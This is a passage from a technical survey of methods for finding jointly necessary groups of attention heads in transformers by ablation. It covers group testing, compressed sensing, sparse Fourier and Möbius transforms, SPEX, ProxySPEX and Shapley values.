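Number the heads from 1 to 1,024 in any order. Suppose P is head 300, B is head 700, no head is critical, and there are no other groups. Ablating the first L heads is harmful exactly when L is at least 700, because only those sets include both P and B. A binary search on L therefore finds the shortest harmful prefix. The experimenter ablates the first 512 heads (harmless), then the first 768 (harmful), then 640 (harmless), 704 (harmful), 672, 688 and 696 (all harmless), 700 (harmful), and finally 698 and 699 (both harmless). These ten queries show that the shortest harmful prefix has length 700, so head 700 must belong to the pair.

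The experimenter now keeps head 700 ablated and searches for the shortest prefix that is harmful together with it. Prefixes of 349, 305, 302 and 300 heads are harmful, while those of 174, 261, 283, 294 and 299 are harmless, so head 300 is the partner. The whole search took 19 queries. It can take at most 20, ten for each head, and the information bound for finding one pair among 523,776 is 19.

Angluin and Chen prove that a search of this type also works for larger groups, finding a complete group of r heads in about r log₂ N queries without knowing r in advance. After finding each member, the experimenter ablates only the members found so far to see whether they already form a complete group. The table leaves out these checks, which add one query per member.

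| Heads in the group | Possible groups among 1,024 heads | Information bound | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 523,776 | 19 | 20 |
| 3 | 178,433,024 | 28 | 30 |
| 4 | about 45.5 billion | 36 | 40 |

At a tenth of a second per query, the search for a group of four would take four seconds instead of 144 years, but most of its queries would ablate hundreds of heads.

Angluin and Chen also reduce the number of rounds by giving each vertex a binary number and splitting on its digits. For a single hidden pair, this gives a simple two-round procedure. Each of the 1,024 heads gets a ten-digit binary number. For each digit, the experimenter runs one query that ablates all heads with a 0 there and another that ablates all heads with a 1. One of the two queries is positive if P and B share that digit, and neither is positive if they differ. These 20 queries can run in parallel.

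To find out which values of the differing digits belong to the same head, the experimenter takes one of these digits as a reference and compares it with each of the others by ablating all heads in which the two digits are equal. P and B have opposite values in both digits, so this set contains either both heads or neither. This takes at most nine more queries, for a total of 29.

### Why several groups can be much harder to find

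After finding one pair, the experimenter has to look for others without the first one causing another positive result. The simplest algorithm in Abasi, Bshouty and Mazzawi (2014), *On Exact Learning Monotone DNF from Membership Queries*, leaves one member of each known group intact and ablates everything else. If the result is positive, the ablated set must contain a new group, and the prefix search will find it. If it is negative, the experimenter leaves a different choice of members intact. For any undiscovered group, at least one choice ablates all its members, because the group cannot contain every member of a known group.

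With five known pairs there are at most 32 choices. Finding five pairs and confirming that there are no more takes at most 163 queries, 100 for the prefix searches and 63 for the choices. The information bound for five pairs is 89 queries. But with 20 known pairs there can be over a million choices, about twice the number of pairs in the whole model.

Better algorithms avoid this explosion for pairs. In *Learning a Hidden Graph Using O(log N) Queries per Edge*, Angluin and Chen find s hidden pairs with a number of queries proportional to s log N. In *Adaptive Learning a Hidden Hypergraph*, D'yachkov, Vorobyev and colleagues (2016) bound the constant by 12 for large N. With a constant of 12, finding 20 pairs among 1,024 heads would take about 2,400 queries.

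The general results are less encouraging for larger groups. If there are at most s groups with at most r heads in each, any method needs roughly rs log₂ N queries just to identify the groups. Abasi and colleagues give the further terms below, up to constant factors.

| Case | Unavoidable extra queries | Extra queries that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| r much larger than s | (r/s)^(s−1) | r^(s−1) |
| s much larger than r | (2s/r)^(r/2) | √r · (3e)^r · log s · s^(r/2+1), with randomisation |

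With 100 groups, the unavoidable term for many small groups is about 2,500 if the groups have up to four heads and about 390,000 if they have up to eight. The term grows because groups can hide one another. Suppose there are four blocks of ten heads, every two heads in the same block form a jointly necessary pair, and one further group contains a single head from each block. Any query that ablates two heads from one block is positive because of that pair, so it gives no information about the group of four. To detect that group, a query has to ablate exactly one head per block, and the right one each time, out of 10,000 possible combinations.

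A few large groups can also make another large group hard to find. Suppose a behaviour fails when all ten heads in block X are ablated, when all ten in block Y are ablated, or when nine particular heads from each block are ablated together. To detect this last group of 18, a query must ablate all of it and leave the remaining head in each block intact, because ablating either whole block causes failure by itself. There are 100 ways to leave one head intact in each block, and only one of them tests for the group of 18.

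These are worst cases, and trained networks may not contain anything like them. Angluin and Chen prove that if all groups have the same size r, the number of queries grows only in proportion to the number of groups, but with a factor of 2^(4r), which is 4,096 for groups of three. D'yachkov and colleagues go further and match the information bound of rs log₂ N queries for any fixed group size r and number of groups s as the number of heads N grows. Their algorithm also tests small subsets of the heads it has found. This step does not affect the asymptotic result because the number of tests does not depend on N, but it matters at 1,024 heads. Five groups of four can involve 20 heads, which have 6,195 subsets of up to four members, while the information bound is about 200 queries.

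Groups that don't overlap are easier to find in theory. Balkanski, Hanguir and Wang (2022), in *Learning Low Degree Hypergraphs*, find such groups of any size with on the order of N log⁵ N queries. But for 1,024 heads this expression is about 100 million, so testing every pair directly takes far fewer queries if the goal is to find pairs.

Another structure seems more natural for a network. *Concomitant Group Testing* (2023) studies tests that are positive only if they contain at least one item from each of several disjoint sets. This would describe a behaviour with two redundant routes, one a chain of three heads and the other a chain of four, where losing any head breaks its route. There are 12 jointly necessary pairs, each with one head from each route, but only seven heads to find. The prefix search finds one head from each route in at most 20 queries. If the experimenter then keeps one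 of these two heads ablated, every head on the other route becomes critical, and ordinary binary splitting can find them. Doing this for both routes brings the total to at most 77 queries.

Fixed designs need many queries here too. The experimenter must choose the queries in advance so that, whichever groups are hidden, each one is fully ablated in some query that leaves at least one member of every other group intact. For arbitrary hidden pairs, Austhof and colleagues cite a lower bound on the number of queries that grows as s² log N until it reaches the order of N². They show that far fewer queries suffice when the groups are random, and *A Fast Hierarchical Splitting Approach for Non-Adaptive Learning of Random Hypergraphs* (2026) extends binary splitting to random groups of three. Nobody knows whether redundant heads in trained networks are scattered randomly enough for these results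 to apply.

### Critical heads hide pairs

In the earlier case, where H is critical and {P, B} is a jointly necessary pair, every query that ablates H is positive, whatever else it ablates. If H comes before at least one of P and B in the numbering, the shortest harmful prefix ends at H, and the search finds H but not the pair. This masking is severe when there are several critical heads. With five, a random query that ablates half the heads has only a 1 in 32 chance of leaving all five intact, so about 97% of such queries give no information about pairs.

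The remedy is to find the critical heads first and leave them intact in every later query. Testing each head individually is enough to find the critical ones. With H intact, the damage depends only on P and B, so the 20-query search works.

Setting H aside loses no jointly necessary groups, because a group that contained H would not be minimal. *Non-Adaptive Learning a Hidden Hipergraph* (2015) gives a simple example of why the theory excludes groups inside other groups. If item 1 alone makes a test positive, no query can show whether {1, 2} is also a group. But the search can't show that H helps P and B. It only identifies which ablations destroy the behaviour, so other experiments have to establish how the heads work together.

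### From a graded score to a yes or no

Ablation produces a score, and the experimenter has to choose a threshold at which the behaviour counts as destroyed. The choice is easy if the score is always near 0 or 1, but harder if many heads each matter slightly. If 500 heads each contribute 0.1% of the score and their effects add, ablating all of them removes half of it. A threshold of one half would then give a positive result without any hidden group, and the prefix search would report whichever head pushed the total past the threshold.

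Two checks would expose this error. The experimenter can ablate only the reported pair and see whether the behaviour fails. The experimenter can also repeat the search with the heads in a different order. The search will find a real pair again, but if the failure came from many small effects adding up, it will usually end at a different head.

Dorfman saw the same problem with graded measurements. If a laboratory pools n samples of a chemical, the pool's impurity is the average of the samples' impurities. Retesting every pool above 1/n of the acceptable limit catches every bad sample but also causes many needless retests. A higher threshold avoids some needless retests but misses some bad samples.

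In *Threshold Group Testing*, Damaschke studies tests that are positive if the pool contains at least u relevant items, negative if it contains at most l, and unpredictable in between. Suppose a behaviour always survives the loss of up to three heads from some relevant set and always fails after the loss of six or more. The gap, u − l − 1, is then two. If the relevant set contains at least eight heads, Damaschke proves that an experimenter can identify it with at most two wrong inclusions and at most two omissions. More queries cannot guarantee a better result, because the unpredictable answers may be consistent with the wrong set. Without a gap, identifying p relevant items among N exactly takes on the order of (p + u²) log N tests.

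Damaschke's main results treat all relevant items as interchangeable, which real heads are not. However, the paper mentions factors of different importance and knock-out experiments in cell biology as possible applications. *Efficient and error-tolerant schemes for non-adaptive complex group testing* (2019) uses a more flexible model that gives every group its own threshold. This would suit a set of four backups in which losing any three destroys the behaviour.

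### Noisy answers

Scores also vary with the choice of prompts, so a query whose score is near the threshold can give the wrong answer. In an adaptive search, one wrong answer misdirects all the later queries. If each answer has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, all 20 answers are right only 36% of the time. Running every query three times and taking the majority raises this to 86% but takes 60 queries. Each repetition needs new prompts, because a deterministic network gives the same answer to the same prompts.

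Designs that tolerate errors need more tests. *A framework for generalized group testing with inhibitors* (Bui, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2018) reviews the known results. One fixed design finds up to d single defective items despite up to z wrong answers, using on the order of d² log N + dz tests. In the corresponding result for hidden groups, z multiplies the whole count instead of adding a term. An experimenter working with a language model can avoid some of these extra tests by verifying the result. Three queries, ablating P alone, B alone and both together, are enough to reject a false pair, but they don't prevent the search from missing a real one.

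### Heads that restore the behaviour when ablated

All the searches described so far assume that damage is monotone, meaning that ablating more heads never restores the behaviour. This assumption is false for GPT-2. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) describes a search for small sets of heads whose joint ablation raises a model's accuracy.

In group testing, an inhibitor is an item that turns a positive test negative. Suppose that ablating head 800 cancels the damage from ablating P and B, at positions 300 and 700. Ablating the first 700 to 799 heads is then harmful, but ablating the first 800 or more is not. An experimenter who ablates all 1,024 heads will therefore see no damage and may conclude that there is nothing to find. A search that starts from a harmful set will still end at a head whose ablation changes a harmless set into a harmful one. This effect is real, but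 it may depend on many of the other ablated heads, and the search may not lead to a small group.

Some group testing designs can cope with inhibitors. In the simplest model, where one inhibitor cancels any number of defective items, Bui and colleagues cite a randomised method that finds d defective items among h inhibitors using on the order of (d + h) log N tests. Finding the inhibitors as well raises this to (d + h²) log N. The review also covers work on recovering hidden groups when inhibitors are present.

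Bui and colleagues add hybrid items, which behave as defective in some tests and as inhibitors in others. A head might behave this way if its effect depends on which other heads are intact. They count 7,225,344 variants of the resulting problem and offer a general framework for them, but they leave it to future work to formally define when a hybrid item changes roles.

Bui and colleagues propose using this framework to classify biological neurons. Excitatory neurons would be the defective items and inhibitory neurons the inhibitors, and a test would record whether a group of neurons makes another neuron fire. Firing is all or nothing, so the test needs no arbitrary threshold. The proposal is theoretical, and they acknowledge that the ideal version requires a neuron that receives connections from every neuron in the test, which may not exist. The version they consider feasible only separates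 neurons that fire from those that don't.

*Online neural connectivity estimation with ensemble stimulation* (2020) applies noisy group testing to the simpler problem of finding which individual neurons influence a target, by stimulating several at once. It treats a test as positive if any one of the stimulated neurons would have produced the response alone, so it does not search for hidden groups. The difficulties are reversed in an artificial network, where an experimenter can ablate any set of heads precisely but the output is seldom all or nothing.

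### Ablating hundreds of heads at once

The most doubtful assumption may be that the network still works with hundreds of heads ablated. The first query of the prefix search ablates 512 heads, and if ablating any 512 heads breaks the model, the result is positive for reasons unrelated to P and B.

Activation patching reduces this problem. If two prompts have the same length and end in the same token, overwriting every head's output with its value from the corrupted prompt reproduces the corrupted run's prediction exactly. This is because the final token's embedding is the same in both runs, and everything else at that position is determined by the heads' outputs. The model therefore still works when all its heads are ablated this way, but it gives a different answer. Patching only some of the heads still mixes activations from the two prompts, and small effects can still add up.

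The other solution is to use smaller pools. A query on 32 heads tests 496 pairs at once, so covering all 523,776 pairs requires at least 1,056 queries. A geometric arrangement called an affine plane achieves this minimum. It places the 1,024 heads on a 32-by-32 grid and defines 1,056 "lines" of 32 heads each, such that every two heads share exactly one line. If there are no critical heads, an experimenter can ablate each line and then locate a hidden pair within the positive line using at most ten more queries. The total of 1,066 is far above 20 but only slightly more than the 1,024 queries needed to test each head individually, and no query ablates more than about 3% of the heads. Triples are harder to cover, requiring at least 1,104 queries even with pools of 100 heads.

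### Use on transformers

No published study appears to have applied hypergraph group testing to the components of a transformer. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses similar search theory, but to find individual heads whose ablation most reduces task performance.

Current practice relies more on greedy searches. One of the two search procedures in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) builds up a set of heads to suppress together. Each step adds the head that causes the largest further drop in the score, and the search stops after ten heads or when the further drop is less than 5% of the first one. Ten steps over 1,024 heads would take 10,195 queries. The method can find a pair if redundancy is incomplete, because suppressing P alone then causes a small drop and suppressing B afterwards causes a large one. But in the H-P-B example,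 it would select H first. This would destroy the behaviour, so no other head could lower the score further and the search would stop without finding P or B.

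## Compressed sensing and sparse transforms for recovering interactions

Compressed sensing uses the full value of each score, whereas group testing reduces it to a yes or no and so loses information when the score is graded. The experimenter ablates many random sets of heads, records each score, and looks for a short list of effects that explains all the scores. The method extends to pairs and larger sets, and researchers have used it to find interactions among about a thousand words of a prompt. Its assumptions are easier to defend for words than for attention heads.

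### Recovering single effects from random ablations

Suppose an experimenter runs M queries on a model with N heads. Let A be a table with one row per query and one column per head, containing 1 where the query ablates the head and 0 elsewhere. If the effects of the heads add, the measured damages y satisfy

y = Ax + e,

where xⱼ is the damage from ablating head j and e is noise. When M is smaller than N, infinitely many lists x fit the data. The Lasso picks the one that minimises

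‖y − Ax‖²/(2M) + λ Σ |xⱼ|.

The second term pushes small effects to exactly zero, so the solution uses few heads. A penalty on the squared effects would instead spread each effect over many heads.

Candes, Romberg and Tao (2005), in *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, prove that a close relative of this method works when A satisfies a condition based on the restricted isometry property. They minimise Σ |xⱼ| among all lists that fit the data to within the noise level ε. Let δₛ be the smallest number such that, for every set of at most s columns of A and every list c of weights on them, the squared length of the weighted sum lies between (1 − δₛ)‖c‖² and (1 + δₛ)‖c‖². A small δₛ means that any s columns are nearly perpendicular, so two different short lists of effects can't produce almost the same scores. If x has at most k non-zero entries and δ₃ₖ + 3δ₄ₖ <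 2, the error in the recovered list is at most a constant times ε, where the constant is about 8.8 when δ₄ₖ is 1/5. Without noise, the recovery is exact. If the entries of x beyond the k largest are small instead of zero, the error grows only in proportion to their total size.

Checking this condition for a given large matrix is computationally intractable, but random matrices of +1s and −1s (suitably scaled) satisfy it with very high probability once M reaches a constant times k log(N/k). For five important heads among 1,024, k log₂(N/k) is about 38. *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery* (2011) cites a proof that any matrix with a guarantee of this type needs at least on the order of k log(N/k) measurements.

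Choosing each measurement based on the results of earlier ones hardly helps in compressed sensing. Donoho, in *Compressed Sensing*, proves that if the absolute values of the effects have a bounded sum, adaptive measurements can at best halve the worst-case error. In group testing with guaranteed success, by contrast, fixed designs need far more queries than adaptive ones.

An ablation table contains 0s and 1s rather than +1s and −1s. If each query ablates each head with probability one half, the difference doesn't matter, because adding a constant term to the regression converts one coding into the other. Lower ablation rates make the columns less informative. At a rate of 5%, a column's variance is 0.0475 instead of 0.25, so with the same noise, it takes about five times as many queries to estimate an effect with the same precision.

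### A linear fit to a redundant pair

The additive model is wrong for the H-P-B example, in which the behaviour needs the helper H and at least one of P and B, but the fit still gives some information about P and B. With many queries, a head's weight approaches the average damage from ablating it, taken over the random states of the other heads. Ablating P does damage only when H is intact and B is ablated, so at an ablation rate of q, P has a weight of q(1 − q). B has the same weight by symmetry, and H has a weight of 1 − q².

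At a rate of 50%, P and B therefore score 0.25 each and H scores 0.75. Unlike single ablation, random ablation detects both redundant heads. At a rate of 5%, their weights shrink to 0.0475, which noise can easily hide. Like the EAP-IG scores, the weights don't show that P and B back each other up. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, which fits a Lasso to attention heads, explicitly treats interactions as noise.

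Measuring an interaction between two heads directly requires queries that ablate both, and these are rare at low ablation rates. If each query ablates each head independently with probability q, it ablates a given pair with probability q². When q is 5%, this probability is 0.25%, so the expected number of queries that ablate the pair is less than one in 300.

| Ablation rate | Heads ablated per query, of 1,024 | Expected joint ablations of a given pair in 300 queries | Of a given triple |
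|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 102 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 205 | 12 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 512 | 75 | 37.5 |

With 300 queries at the 5% rate, about 47% of all pairs are never ablated together, so the data contain no direct evidence about nearly a quarter of a million pairs. A pair that is ablated together once shares its query with about 50 other heads, any of which could explain the result. Three hundred queries is a realistic number for single effects, since the head-localisation experiments just mentioned use between 100 and 400.

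### Pairs and larger sets as unknowns

The Lasso can estimate interactions if the table has a column for each pair or larger set. In principle this takes few extra queries, because the number needed grows only logarithmically with the number of unknowns. If k = 20 effects matter, k log₂(N/k) is about 114 when the candidates are 1,024 single heads, 294 when they also include all pairs, and 462 when they also include all triples. These figures leave out the constant factor, and the theorem for independent random entries does not apply directly because the interaction columns are products of other columns. Computation is a more immediate obstacle, since the table has about 179 million columns when all triples are included.

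The choice of column matters too. A pair's column can simply contain 1 when a query ablates both heads, which leads to the Möbius coefficients introduced earlier. But at a 50% ablation rate, this column has a correlation of 0.58 with each head's own column, and correlated columns are hard to tell apart in noisy data.

The Fourier basis avoids these correlations. For any set T of components, define a parity that is +1 if an even number of T's members are intact and −1 if an odd number are. The Fourier coefficient of T is the average, over all 2ⁿ sets S of intact components, of the score multiplied by this parity:

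F(T) = 2⁻ⁿ Σ (−1)^(|S ∩ T|) v(S).

At a 50% ablation rate, the parities of different sets are uncorrelated, and every query provides some information about every coefficient. Small errors in the scores cause only small errors in the coefficients, because the mean squared error of the scores across all ablation patterns equals the sum of the squared errors of the coefficients. In contrast, the Möbius coefficient of five components is a sum of 32 scores with alternating signs. If the scores have independent errors of equal size, the error of this sum is nearly six times as large as the error of a single score.

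For the H-P-B example, the Fourier coefficients of the score are as follows.

| Set | Fourier coefficient |
|---|---|
| empty set | 3/8 |
| {H} | −3/8 |
| {P} and {B} | −1/8 each |
| {H, P} and {H, B} | 1/8 each |
| {P, B} | −1/8 |
| {H, P, B} | 1/8 |

The Möbius coefficients follow from

m(S) = (−2)^|S| Σ F(T), summed over all sets T that contain S.

For {H, P}, this gives 4 × (1/8 + 1/8) = 1, and for {P, B} it gives 4 × (−1/8 + 1/8) = 0, matching the earlier table. A similar formula with alternating signs gives the damage coefficients measured from the intact model, including the 1 for {P, B}. Swapping intact and ablated as the starting point, or swapping score and damage, changes the constant term and the signs of some Fourier coefficients, but not the size of any interaction.

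However, the Fourier basis can be less sparse than the Möbius basis. The H-P-B score has three non-zero Möbius coefficients, but all eight of its Fourier coefficients are non-zero. The damage from ablating ten fully redundant heads has only one non-zero Möbius coefficient when measured from the intact model, but it has 1,024 non-zero Fourier coefficients, each of size 1/1,024. A random half-ablation removes all ten heads in only about one of every 1,024 queries, so a large redundant group barely affects the averages the method uses.

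### The sparse Möbius transform

*Learning to Understand* combines a sparse transform with group testing so that it doesn't have to list every possible interaction. The algorithm works for any function of a set, so the experimenter can start from the intact model and measure the damage from ablating sets of heads. Suppose the experimenter divides the 1,024 heads into two pools, and H falls in pool 1 while P and B fall in pool 2. Four queries ablate neither pool, only pool 1, only pool 2 and both pools, and the damages are 0, 1, 1 and 1 respectively. The Möbius coefficients are 1 for pool 1, 1 for pool 2 and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the two pools together.

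Each of these coefficients sums all the interactions that involve exactly those pools. Pool 1 contains {H}, pool 2 contains {P, B}, and the combination of both contains {H, P, B}. A head can belong to more than one pool. With b pools there are 2ᵇ such sums, or bins. The algorithm then has three steps.

1. It finds out which heads produced the value in a bin by repeating the queries with some extra heads kept intact. For the bin with {P, B}, the value stays at 1 if the protected heads include neither P nor B, and falls to 0 if they include either. This is an ordinary group test in which P and B are the defective items, so a standard design can identify them.

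2. It checks whether the bin contains only one interaction. If so, each repetition either preserves the whole value or removes it. Any other ratio means that several interactions share the bin.

3. It uses three different assignments of heads to pools. Interactions that share a bin in one assignment may be alone in another. Once the algorithm has identified an interaction, it subtracts the coefficient from the other bins that contain it, which may leave a different interaction alone there. It repeats this until no more bins can be resolved.

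For K non-zero coefficients among n components, the algorithm needs on the order of Kn queries. If no interaction involves more than t components, this falls to the order of Kt log n. The experimenter can choose all the queries in advance and run them in parallel. The saving is small for small problems. With six words and four interactions, the algorithm takes 56 queries, compared with 64 for an exhaustive search. In simulations with 1,000 inputs and 100 interactions, it recovered the function perfectly from about 100,000 queries, or 10⁻²⁹⁴ percent of all possible queries.

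The proofs assume that the K interactions are chosen uniformly at random from all possible ones. In the bound for low-order interactions, t may grow no faster than n to the power 0.409, the same limit as in the group testing result for fixed designs. The version that allows noise also assumes independent Gaussian errors in the bins and non-zero coefficients of equal size. According to *Learning to Understand*, the equal-size condition is due to limitations of group testing theory, and a minimum size is enough in practice.

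Random placement is a doubtful assumption for a network. In the H-P-B example, the triple contains both the single head and the pair. *Learning to Understand* acknowledges that words in strong pairs are likely to also appear in important triples, and suggests that a better algorithm could use this pattern.

There is some evidence for sparsity. Three models had about 20 inputs each, few enough to compute all of the roughly one million Möbius coefficients per model, and a few thousand of these reproduced the output almost perfectly. Noise is a bigger problem. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the sparse Möbius transform fails in practice because the Möbius basis amplifies noise.

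### SPEX

SPEX (Spectral Explainer) keeps the bins but replaces the Möbius basis with the Fourier basis. Kang and colleagues apply it to prompts, where the features are words or sentences, and they mask features instead of ablating heads. They first give each feature a random eight-digit binary code. Each of the 256 possible eight-digit settings then defines one query. A feature stays in the prompt if its code and the setting share a 1 at an odd number of positions, and otherwise it is masked. Each query therefore masks about half of the features.

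A Fourier transform of the 256 scores gives 256 bins. An interaction's bin is the digit-by-digit sum of its members' codes, with 1 + 1 = 0. Many interactions share each bin, but if only a few interactions are large, most of them will be the only large one in their bin.

To identify the interaction in each bin, the experimenter then repeats all 256 queries with a chosen set of features reversed, so that masked features become present and present ones become masked. This changes the sign of an interaction's coefficient if the interaction contains an odd number of the reversed features, and leaves it unchanged otherwise. Repeating this with many sets gives each interaction a characteristic pattern of signs.

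SPEX chooses the reversed sets with a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code from digital communications. Such a code normally adds check digits to a message so that the receiver can repair errors. Here the message is a list of 0s and 1s that marks the members of the interaction, and the signs supply its check digits. The decoder starts by assuming that the message is all zeros, so it treats every member of the interaction as an error to repair. It succeeds if

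members of the interaction + wrong signs ≤ t.

Kang and colleagues set t to 5, so their method can recover an interaction of three words despite two wrong signs, an interaction of five only if every sign is correct, and an interaction of six not at all. Soft decoding, a refinement, relaxes these limits somewhat by giving less weight to signs from values near zero.

After decoding an interaction, SPEX estimates its coefficient, subtracts it from every bin that contains it, and tries the remaining bins again. As in the sparse Möbius transform, three independent sets of codes help to separate interactions that share a bin. For inputs of 974 to 1,992 features, the full design takes 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 queries. That is a lot of computation, but far less than testing each of the more than nine trillion groups of five among 1,024 features. Using four-digit codes reduces the number of queries to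 2,688 but leaves fewer bins to separate the interactions.

Kang and colleagues measure accuracy on new random masks by R², the share of the variation in the model's output that the recovered coefficients predict. The table compares SPEX with the better of two methods that give each feature a single weight, and with a regression on all single features and pairs. The sentiment inputs are film reviews. DROP tests reasoning over paragraphs, and HotpotQA's questions require facts from several articles.

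| Task and input length | SPEX | Single weights | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Sentiment, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | not feasible |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 | not feasible |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | not feasible |

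SPEX has little or no advantage over listing every pair when inputs are short enough to do that. It still runs on long inputs, where it predicts consistently better than single weights, but it recovers less there. On the shortest reviews it found an average of 370 coefficients and reached an R² of 1.00, but on the longest it found an average of only 82, fewer than one per ten words. Long reviews probably contain many small effects that SPEX misses.

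In a case study, GPT-4o mini answered a trivial variant of the trolley problem wrongly 92% of the time. SPEX attributed the errors partly to an interaction among four words: two occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) later tested this in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* by rewriting the prompt. Replacing "trolley" with words such as "tram" made little difference, but replacing all four words reduced the failure rate to nearly zero. This supports a joint effect, although a stricter test would also replace "pulling" and "lever" alone.

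SPEX has no recovery theorem of its own, since Kang and colleagues leave the theoretical analysis to future work. They also report that, without their modifications, the sparse Fourier algorithm failed on every problem in the paper.

### ProxySPEX

SPEX assumes that important interactions are few and small, but it doesn't assume any relation between them. Butler and colleagues found in their experiments that when a large set of features has a large Fourier coefficient, its subsets usually do too. Using this relation reduces the number of queries. To measure how often it holds, they take the sets with the k largest coefficients, remove one feature at a time from each, and count how often the smaller set is also among the k largest. On a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, the average was above 80%.

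Single features raise this average, because removing the only member leaves the empty set, which usually has a large coefficient. A second measure provides better evidence. Nearly 100% of the sets with top coefficients could be built by adding one member at a time so that every set along the way also had a top coefficient.

ProxySPEX exploits this hierarchy with gradient-boosted trees, a standard machine-learning method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. It has four steps:

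1. Mask random halves of the features and record the model's output.
2. Train the trees to predict the output from the mask.
3. Compute the Fourier coefficients of the trees exactly and keep the largest.
4. If it improves accuracy on held-out data, re-estimate the chosen coefficients by regression.

A tree grows by repeatedly adding the split that most improves its predictions. It can easily find an interaction between two features if one of them has an effect alone, because it splits on that feature first and then on the other.

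The third step works backwards from the ends of the branches. Suppose a node splits on component i, and a set S that does not contain i has coefficient L in the branch where i is ablated and R in the branch where i is intact. Then S gets (L + R)/2, and S with i added gets (L − R)/2. In the H-P-B example, a tree can split on H, then P, then B. At the B node, the score is 0 with B ablated and 1 with B intact, so the empty set gets 1/2 and {B} gets −1/2. Combining these with the constant score of 1 on the branch where P is intact gives 3/4 for the empty set and −1/4 each for {P}, {B} and {P, B}. The same step at H gives the eight coefficients in the earlier table.

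Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX needs about ten times fewer model runs than SPEX to reach the same R². Around 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set. The speedup in total time was smaller, about threefold for a small sentiment model and fivefold for an image-and-text model, because training the trees also takes time. For n features, their comparisons used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n queries, a rule they borrow from compressed sensing as a heuristic. For 1,024 features, that is 20,480 to 81,920 queries.

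Redundant groups satisfy the hierarchy perfectly, even though ablating only part of a jointly necessary group does no damage to the intact model. Fourier coefficients average over half-ablated models, where some members of the group are already missing and the rest matter individually. A ten-head redundant group therefore has a nonzero coefficient for each of its 1,024 subsets. These coefficients are tiny, which makes the group difficult for ProxySPEX to recover.

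The hierarchy fails for a behaviour that breaks when exactly one of two heads is ablated but survives when both or neither are. Ablating either head has no effect when averaged over the two states of the other, so an initial split on either head does not reduce a tree's error. Butler and colleagues confirm in simulations that boosted trees do worse on sparse functions without a hierarchy.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) raises another objection, that ProxySPEX's coefficients describe the trees, which may differ from the model. ProxySHAP, the method it introduces, computes interactions from deep trees much faster and can use the same queries to estimate the remaining difference between the trees and the model. It had lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets.

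However, the correction becomes unreliable when the number of components, n, is large, because for interactions of order k ≥ 2 its variance can grow as n^(k−1) divided by the number of queries. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 components, and otherwise only when the number of queries is much larger than n^(k−1). For 1,024 heads, that means far more than a thousand queries for pairs and far more than a million for triples. Without the correction, ProxySHAP's answers, like ProxySPEX's, are only as accurate as the trees.

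### Where the guarantees stop

All these methods need the interactions to be sparse. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* finds that the largest 3% to 5% of interactions closely reproduce a language model's output on every masked version of a prompt. Checking this requires all 2ⁿ masks of n features, so it is possible only when n is small. A fixed percentage would not be sparse enough for 1,024 heads, because even a tiny fraction of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible interactions is too many to recover. The number of important interactions must stay small as the number of components grows.

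Ablation experiments also differ from the theorems in that much of what looks like noise in a simple fit is real interaction that the fit leaves out. Fitting single weights to the H-P-B example at a 50% ablation rate leaves an unexplained part of the score with a standard deviation of 0.25, even with perfect measurements. The bound by Candes and colleagues, with its constant of 8.8, then allows a total error of 2.2 in the Fourier coefficients, although those of P and B are only 1/8 each. The guarantee still holds, but it is too loose to be useful for either head.

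Typical errors are much smaller than the worst case. With 300 random queries, the leftover interaction would add an error of only about 0.014 to each coefficient. The experimenter can reduce this error only by testing more sets of heads. Averaging each query over more prompts reduces sampling noise but not this error.

The most serious problem for attention heads is that the Fourier methods work with half-ablated models. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) gives several conditions for sparse interactions, including that the average output must not fall too sharply as fewer input variables remain. While a film review often keeps its overall tone with half of its words missing, a network with half of its heads set to zero may produce nonsense whichever half is missing. Butler and colleagues partly compensate for this in their experiment on heads by scaling up the outputs of the remaining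 heads.

As in group testing, critical heads hide interactions. With ten critical heads, only about 42 of the 43,008 queries in the large SPEX design would score above zero. The solution is again to find the critical heads first and keep them intact, but this doesn't help if the model fails because it loses many individually unimportant heads at once.

Lowering the ablation rate q keeps more of the model working but makes joint ablations rarer. Suppose the model has c critical heads that the experimenter has not yet identified. A query provides evidence about a redundant pair only if it ablates both members and none of the critical heads, which has probability q²(1 − q)ᶜ. This probability is highest at q = 2/(c + 2). With five critical heads, the best rate is about 29%, and 1.5% of queries are informative, or between four and five in 300. At a rate of 5%, only 0.2% are informative.

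SPEX cannot use a lower ablation rate without a new design, because its binary codes leave each feature intact in half of the queries. ProxySPEX can train its trees on any set of queries. But if those queries ablate only a few heads each, the trees' Fourier coefficients will depend on predictions for half-ablated models, which the training data did not include. Using the trees to compute damage coefficients from the intact model would be safer, since for a pair these require predictions only for ablating neither head, either one, or both.

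## Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap as measures of interaction

A sparse Fourier fit can contain hundreds of coefficients, and none of them directly measures how much of a behaviour depends on a given head or pair. Cooperative game theory gives a more readable summary by assigning each head or set of heads a share of the score, so that the shares add up to the total. There are several ways to assign the shares, and they give different results even for three heads.

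### The Shapley value

If all heads start ablated and are restored one at a time in a random order, a head's Shapley value is the average change in the score when it is restored. In the H-P-B example, the behaviour needs H and at least one of P and B. Restoring H completes the behaviour in four of the six possible orders, while P completes it only in the order H, P, B, and B only in the order H, B, P. The Shapley values are therefore 2/3 for H and 1/6 each for P and B.

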